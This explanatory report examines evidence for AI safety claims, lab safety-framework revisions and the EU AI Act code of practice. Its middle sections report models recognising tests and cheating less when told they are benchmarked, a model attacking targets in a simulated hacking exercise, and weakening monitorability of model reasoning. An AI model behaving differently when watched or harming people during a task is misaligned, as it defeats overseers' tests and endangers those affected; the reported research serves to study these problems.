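| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |

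To show that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, a lab would need to run about three million tests without a failure. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how much harm each failure could do, since one successful attack on a hospital network could be far worse than three thousand rude answers.

The bound also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question may amount to little more than one test. Attackers are a further problem because they search for requests that make the model fail and then repeat them, rather than picking requests at random. A model that fails on one prompt in a million may therefore fail every time for someone who has found that prompt.

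Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can establish the failure rate of a general-purpose model, because the possible inputs are effectively unlimited. He contrasts AI with commercial aviation, which aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers can calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and the backups they have built in, so they don't have to fly three billion hours to check it. AI developers have neither comparable failure data nor a settled list of ways a model can fail.

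### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its own conduct, in 96% of cases. The calculation above requires tests to resemble real use, and this awareness makes them resemble it less.

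The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently that often. Anthropic's 43% for the same model is lower partly because it counts only cases where the awareness appears to have affected a choice. cheema explains that, to find these cases, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, with 6 as the cut-off. Suspicion alone needn't be a problem, and Anthropic asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested.

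At least one model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) set up a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added a sentence to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

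The author did this work in a couple of days, chose the sentence that had seemed most telling in earlier tests, and calls the results tentative. If they hold more widely, they make it harder to compare models. Fable 5.2 looks about eight times as honest as its predecessor when the sentence is included, but without it the new model cheats less by a margin of under half. A falling rate of misconduct in a lab's tests could mean that models are behaving better, that they are recognising more tests, or both.

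Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI hacking exercise in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. This rule will sometimes count harmless role-play against a model, but without it a lab could explain away almost any bad result.

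Evaluators often look for such reasoning in the text that a model writes while it works, but that text may be becoming a less reliable guide. 凤凰网科技 reports that in another AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

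### Combining the evidence

A safety case lets a lab build a strong conclusion from weaker pieces of evidence. In its August risk report, Anthropic claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It offers four supporting arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and its assessment of their behavior. Anthropic says two of these arguments show only that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

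Arguments combined can reasonably support a stronger conclusion than each does alone, as two drug trials can, provided that they don't share a flaw. Suppose that two tests each miss hidden misalignment one time in five. If the misses are independent, both tests miss it one time in 25. But if a model passes both because it recognises tests, the second pass adds no evidence, and the chance that both miss it is still one in five.

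Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A reviewer would therefore want to know how much each of the four arguments depends on the models not recognising tests.

### What labs leave out

To check any of these inferences, outsiders need to know how the lab got its result. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims into five types and list, for each type, what a reviewer would need and what is usually missing.

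| Type of claim | Example | What a reviewer needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging method, scoring rules, exact version of the model | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
| Better alignment | Training cuts toxic output by 80% | Training set-up, the system that scored answers in training, test software, the original model | The scoring system and the test software |
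| Outside attack tests | Testers found no dangerous help above the threshold | Test protocol, threshold and the reason for it, scope of the tests | Protocol and the reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts | The jailbreaks, the principles used in training, scoring rules, exact version | The jailbreaks and scoring rules |
| Overall risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, testers' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and access for independent testers |

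The last column is their judgment of typical practice, not a count of system cards, and some cards do better. In September, Anthropic published its full scale for expert ratings and the pass marks for its virology tests. But Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that even the most cooperative disclosure falls short. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

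Labs have good reason to withhold some of this material, because a working set of jailbreaks or a detailed bioweapons test could help an attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that labs publish what is safe to publish and show the rest to a confidential panel. A lab that can't show its evidence even to the panel could still describe the result, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. The proposal covers only papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so a lab could avoid it by publishing the same claim in a system card.

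Independent checking seems to be rare in academic research as well. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%.

### How a drug trial differs

Drug companies generally test the product they intend to sell, but participants in Anthropic's human exercises for Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier version without the safeguards. This is a better way to find dangerous abilities, but it means the model tested differs from the one customers get. The crop exercise also lacked a control group, which most drug trials have.

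A drug trial can measure a defined outcome, such as how many patients die within two years. AI evaluators can't wait for a catastrophe, so they measure something they hope will predict one. When the FDA accepts a substitute measure under accelerated approval, a later trial can check whether it predicted the outcome, but nobody can run a trial to confirm that a model's score on a virology test predicts a bioweapons attack.

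Trials are also better at showing that a drug has an effect than at ruling out a rare harm. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the same 0.3% bound applies, and doctors often discover rare side effects only once a drug is on sale. Navaie still makes a modest case for following clinical research, because shared rules of evidence have made claims about treatments more reliable and easier to contest, even though trials can't cover every kind of patient.

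AI evaluators have one advantage over people who test drugs. They can run the same model thousands of times on the same task and change a single sentence, as peralice did, whereas no two patients are identical. A lab could routinely publish how often its models misbehave with and without signs that they are in a test, to give readers some idea how far to discount its other results.

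## How have AI labs changed the standards they set themselves?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since revised their frameworks several times. Each writes its own rules, applies them to its own models and decides when to change them.

Labs defend their revisions by saying that the early thresholds were guesses about dangers nobody had seen yet, and that a lab should correct a guess once it knows better. This is reasonable, but it doesn't justify every kind of revision. If labs were only correcting guesses, they would probably have found some thresholds too lax as well as too strict, and they would probably have revised them whether or not one of their own models was about to cross one.

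### Anthropic's first corrections

Anthropic's first policy required the company to test its models every three months, spend 1% of computing power on getting the models' best performance in tests, and leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. If its safeguards fell behind, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

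In October 2024, Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of this policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed to make the policy more flexible and track compliance better.

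A new version that month extended the interval to six months and replaced the 1% and sixfold figures with general requirements. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons: the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests, and the science of testing couldn't support a precise margin. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can check a deadline far more easily than whether a lab has matched the "expected efforts of potential adversaries". Loosening a rule after breaking it also resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, although Anthropic published its lapses and argued for the change openly.

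The best example of a corrected guess is Anthropic's threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive online without human help. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models with this ability. The October 2024 version required only more tests and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted "some threshold" while it learned more about the threats, and now thought the ability less dangerous at that level. It didn't say how close its models were to the threshold. The same revision also corrected an omission by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

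### From showing danger to ruling it out

The October 2024 version also changed what Anthropic had to prove. In 2023, Anthropic had specified tests in advance, and a model that did well enough on them needed stronger safeguards. Under the new version, the company needed an "affirmative case" that a model was still far from the threshold. As of spring 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or already had the stronger safeguards, so if the evidence was inconclusive, Anthropic could not release the model without those safeguards.

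Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their standards in 2025 by applying safeguards without definitive evidence that they were needed. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), though it hadn't established that the model crossed its threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company describing the step as "precautionary and provisional", because it couldn't clearly rule out the danger. Two months later, OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

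Anthropic had also made ASL-3 easier to meet. On May 14, eight days before it released Opus 4, it revised the security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only insiders working for a highly capable state. It argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to allow than theft. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the requirement. In March, it had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below, calling this needlessly complex.

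A requirement to rule out danger becomes harder to meet as models improve, even if its wording stays the same. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, it replaced the entire policy that had set the threshold.

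### The end of the promise to pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed under its old policy to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry provide a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

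Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

This reason differs from the defence about guesses. Anthropic said the drawbacks of being the only company to insist on the old safeguards might be too great, not that it had found them unnecessary. It conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It made the revision in response to a forecast about other companies, as its own models were getting close to a threshold.

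In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that explains why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve it too. Anthropic must therefore publish a broader range of evidence than before, but weak evidence no longer automatically stops a release.

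The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for how easily people had got the impression of a binding promise to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that if the promise had always been conditional on other companies, the policy could have said so directly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

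The critics have the stronger argument. A right to amend a promise does not make the promise conditional, and employees, customers and officials had relied on the wording they could read.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it rated high or below. In April 2025, the company replaced these ratings with two capability thresholds. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. The main change is from a rating of the remaining risk to a judgment that the safeguards are good enough.

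OpenAI's models were close to the old biology threshold at the time. Two months earlier, the company had said they were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It kept a similar threshold and later applied it to ChatGPT agent. But it stopped tracking persuasion, where several of its models had rated medium, one level below a rating that would have blocked release. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and other policies. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

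Google also softened its language on pausing. In 2024, it said it would pause work or take extra precautions, such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready. In February 2025, it said only that its response might include a pause. This weakened the commitment only slightly, since the 2024 version already allowed an alternative to pausing, and Google did not report a model at a warning threshold until later in 2025. The September 2025 version tightened the rules on internal use by requiring a review of the safety case before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

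In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On the same day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting its framework and that new monitoring was adding about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that Astra was the first model to cross the threshold, rather than redefining Critical to exclude it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

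The 2025 revision, however, allowed OpenAI to continue developing Astra if it judged the safeguards sufficient. Under the 2023 rules, it would have had to stop unless safeguards brought Astra's rating down from critical. Who makes such judgments is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI denies disbanding it.

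### When a rival is less careful

All three frameworks now contain a clause about competitors. Under OpenAI's, added in April 2025, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. Google's clause, from February 2025, is looser: Google's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

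Anthropic's clauses of February 2026 work the other way round, by naming the circumstances in which it will hold itself to a higher standard:

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or has lost its lead |
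| It has "strong evidence" that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protection, and delay until it does |
| It has "strong evidence" that a rival uses a better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The two clauses differ when a lab doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's ordinary requirements stay in force until it has confirmed that the risk has changed. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only once it has good evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack enough information. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but the decision would be its own.

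None of these clauses solves the problem that a lab may fall behind its competitors if it holds back alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on ai-today.org, describes OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds. At each threshold, every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. OpenAI said it had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence would meet it.

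### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The threshold Anthropic has rewritten most often marks the point at which AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | At the lower of two levels, a model that can fully automate entry-level research; at the higher, one that dramatically accelerates the scaling of AI |
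| February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| April 2026 | The same, with progress defined as gains in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

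The February version dropped the level that Anthropic had just found hard to rule out, but it also required the company to report on the risk of sabotage by any widely used model with access to sensitive systems, whether or not the model could automate research.

The July version of the threshold is harder to cross in one respect. Suppose AI progress would be slowing down without AI tools, but the tools make it twice as fast as it would otherwise be, so the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic decided this wouldn't count because it wants to detect progress that reinforces itself and keeps accelerating. That aim is defensible, but METR later found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

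Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the pace of progress with a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the pace means an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's private risk report implied a pace of 1.97 times the baseline, which in this example would mean a gain of about 76 (9^1.97). Measurements this uncertain can't reliably distinguish 76 from 81, so the wording of the threshold and the choice of baseline may decide the result.

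The July policy also says that Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling. On November 10, 2026, in an amended prospectus for its planned sale of shares, the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said with some uncertainty that the model itself hadn't met the threshold.

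Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. In the next version, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Acting on expectations is a stricter standard than waiting for proof, and there is a good case for it. A benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, when it may be too late to prepare. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a test result. Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it.

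The consequences of crossing the threshold are also unclear. Crossing it calls for ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic checks of how models behave, and a better internal search for jailbreaks, but Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. It had already reported completing the work on jailbreaks in October, after comparing an automated system with the findings of outside bug hunters (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. If only future models will cross it, Anthropic could argue that it need not arrange a review until the Trust asks.

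On November 30, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco (2026)) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

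Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February but held back a model in November, although its written policy did not require it to. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he wants companies to slow down. The old policy tied a pause to thresholds and safeguards that outsiders could read about, whereas the November delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied.

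### Which way the standards moved

Anthropic has tightened several of its procedures since February. In April, it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In a July revision, it committed to disclosing every redaction in its public risk reports, but it also reduced the number of employees who must see the full version, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

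Anthropic made one of its thresholds stricter in one respect and looser in another. Until May 2026, the more serious of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording is stricter about damage, since it covers weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19. But it is looser about capability, since the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for rare experts rather than just help. Anthropic said that this better matched the threat it was worried about. In September, when specialists rated Mythos 5.1 well short of a world-leading expert, the new wording made it easier to conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to argue that the model's help wasn't significant.

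The labs have mostly tightened their rules about disclosure and review and added new categories of risk, but they have mostly loosened the rules that would have forced them to stop or to act by a set date. Initial caution would explain some of this pattern, since a lab that starts out too strict has more to loosen. But it can't explain the competitor clauses, which change what a lab will do without any new evidence about its own models.

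### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12.

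| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy long-established practices from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The top scores are lowest in risk analysis, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do it well, or at least that nobody has committed to doing it.

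These percentages reflect what companies have written down, not what they do or how safe they are, and the study records whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. The study comes from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, and three of its authors had helped write the risk management proposal on which they based the criteria. Anthropic's 34% predates its 2026 rewrite. The peer ceiling is more persuasive than the overall scores, because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it.

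Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They also warn that companies that measure their risk against one another's could all loosen their standards together. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. A lab that doesn't state a limit can accept more risk from one model to the next without changing its framework. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which may discourage labs from stating a limit because a vague commitment is harder to violate.

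## What evidence does the European Union demand, and how was that settled?

Since August 2025, the frameworks that labs write for themselves have had a legal counterpart in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which gives the developers of the most capable models four duties. They must evaluate each model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run, what result is good enough or who should check it.

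EU lawmakers left those details to a code of practice, with good reason, since any test they wrote into the law would probably have been obsolete before companies had to use it. The code is voluntary, and signing it doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Act, but a company that refuses to sign must find another way to show that it does.

### Who wrote the code

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts published their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) on November 14, 2024, after receiving nearly 430 submissions. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. Model developers also had their own workshop in October,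 according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). Developers know best whether a rule is workable, but the workshop also gave them an extra chance to argue for lighter rules.

The experts published a second draft in December and a third in March 2025. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, some companies objected to the December draft's requirements that they spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment, report every six months on whether they were following their own frameworks, and give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models. They also wanted the copyright rules to require suitable policies rather than proof of compliance, arguing that requiring proof would reverse the burden of proof.

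The final text has no quota of engineering hours. It requires companies to review their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt them, and to give evaluators "adequate" access. All three changes match the paper's recommendations, but that is weak evidence that the paper caused them, because the first draft had already proposed annual reviews and many others sent comments.

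The drafters planned to attach performance indicators to the commitments so that companies and officials could tell whether a company had met them. They dropped the indicators in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Like Anthropic's decision to drop the figures from its policy, this made compliance harder for outsiders to check.

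In April 2025, the US mission to the EU pressed the Commission and several European governments not to adopt the code as drafted. The Commission published the final version that July, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The Commission and the EU's AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to comply with the Act.

### From the first draft to the final text

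The *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the code that matters most for frontier models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, republishes it on its website.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **External evaluation** | "Sufficient" independent testing before release, with the circumstances left open | Independent testing before release, with two exemptions |
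| **Risks that every signatory must assess** | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; any other systemic risk that the company identifies |
| **Report to the AI Office** | The same report the company uses for its own decision, sent before that decision | A justification for release with supporting evidence, due by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report |

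The final text is firmer on external evaluation. An evaluator counts as independent only if it doesn't depend on the company for money, operations or management. Companies must give evaluators enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. METR had ten with Mythos 5.1, so that review alone would not meet the suggested minimum.

The first exemption covers a model that is at least about as safe as an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any new way the model could cause harm. A lab's new flagship will rarely qualify, because labs release flagships to beat their predecessors, but a smaller and cheaper model often could. The weak point is that the earlier model can be any model that was on sale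 before July 2025, even if nobody outside the company tested it, as long as there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The second exemption applies if a company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption seems to answer a question the drafters published in November 2024 about how the code should allow for an immature evaluation industry. A company could abuse the exemption by offering terms that no evaluator would accept. But the company has to explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions, so officials could at least ask to see the terms.

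The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought companies would find it harder to exempt themselves from outside assessment under the third draft of the Code of Practice than under the second. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the Commission attributes the third draft's improvements to feedback on the second. It doesn't say whose feedback, so this source doesn't show which side prevailed.

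The code also requires companies to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company generally can't delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. These rules protect people who test a released model, but not those who review a lab's internal documents, as METR did in October when Anthropic had a veto over publication.

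### Which risks count

The list of compulsory risks changed most visibly. Automated AI research lost its separate entry, but the final definition of loss of control includes models that create or improve other models on their own. The list no longer includes discrimination at all.

The third draft of the code of practice made it optional for companies to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Eight of the AI Act's negotiators protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas and colleagues, 2025), they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow a law through such a code. They pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The signatories came from the centre-right, liberal, social democratic and green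 groups in the Parliament, and from the Spanish government's negotiating team.

The final text gives them part of what they wanted. Every signatory must now list possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and must consider examples such as discrimination and threats to democratic processes. It then decides which of these are systemic. A risk qualifies only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. A company could reasonably conclude that discrimination fails the first condition, because much weaker models discriminate too.

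The timing suggests that the letter had some effect, but the chairs don't mention the letter in the statement they published with the chapter. They based the narrowing on the Act's definition, which they read as covering only risks that come with frontier capabilities, and the chapter cites the relevant article. The legislators had argued in their letter that this reading confuses which models the law covers with which harms their developers must examine. They were well placed to know what they had intended, although a court would look first at the Act's text.

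The compulsory list can also stop a lab from dropping a risk. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework. Three months later, the code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and OpenAI signed.

### The model report

A signatory must send the AI Office a model report for each new model, although one report may cover several related models. Its core is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin the company allowed and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case. The company must also provide:

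- all test results that bear on the risks, with an account of how it ran and scored the tests and how it tried to get the model's best performance;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks;
- any available reports from the outside evaluators, and its reasons for choosing them;
- a description of its safeguards and their limitations;
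- its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

Requiring random samples prevents a company from picking only its most flattering examples. Much of the list covers information that Vishwarupe and colleagues found missing from published safety claims. The AI Office receives this information unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. Companies have to publish a summary only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

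A company must update the report when something undermines the justification, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. For its most capable models it must send an update at least every six months, unless nothing has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

The final text is weaker than the first draft in two ways. The company no longer has to promise that the AI Office will see the same report its own managers used. It can also submit the report on the day of release, whereas the first draft required it before the company made its decision. The code allows a further delay of up to 15 business days, with the stated aim of making releases easier. An AI company in Europe must have its evidence ready, but it can start selling before any official has read it, unlike a drug company, which must wait for the FDA's approval.

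The company also sets its own standard for acceptable risk. For each compulsory risk, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In November 2024 the drafters asked whether the industry was converging on common levels, but they ended up requiring each company to choose and justify its own. Companies must therefore supply the evidence, but they also decide, at least at first, whether it is sufficient.

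### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it follows the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

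Meta's refusal to sign did not exempt it from the duties in Article 55. It gave up a ready-made way to show compliance, but it can argue for its own. The signatories would have little reason to stay if the AI Office accepted much weaker evidence from Meta than from them.

### From dialogue to formal requests

The Act's duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. During that first year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers.

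In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says they will continue. If they fail, it can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Dialogue is quicker than litigation and probably gets more candid answers, but officials and companies may work out in private what the code's many uses of "appropriate" require. Jasanoff would recognise this as negotiation over the standard, though here the other interested parties don't take part.

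The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. He reports that each request was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than that suggests, and that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

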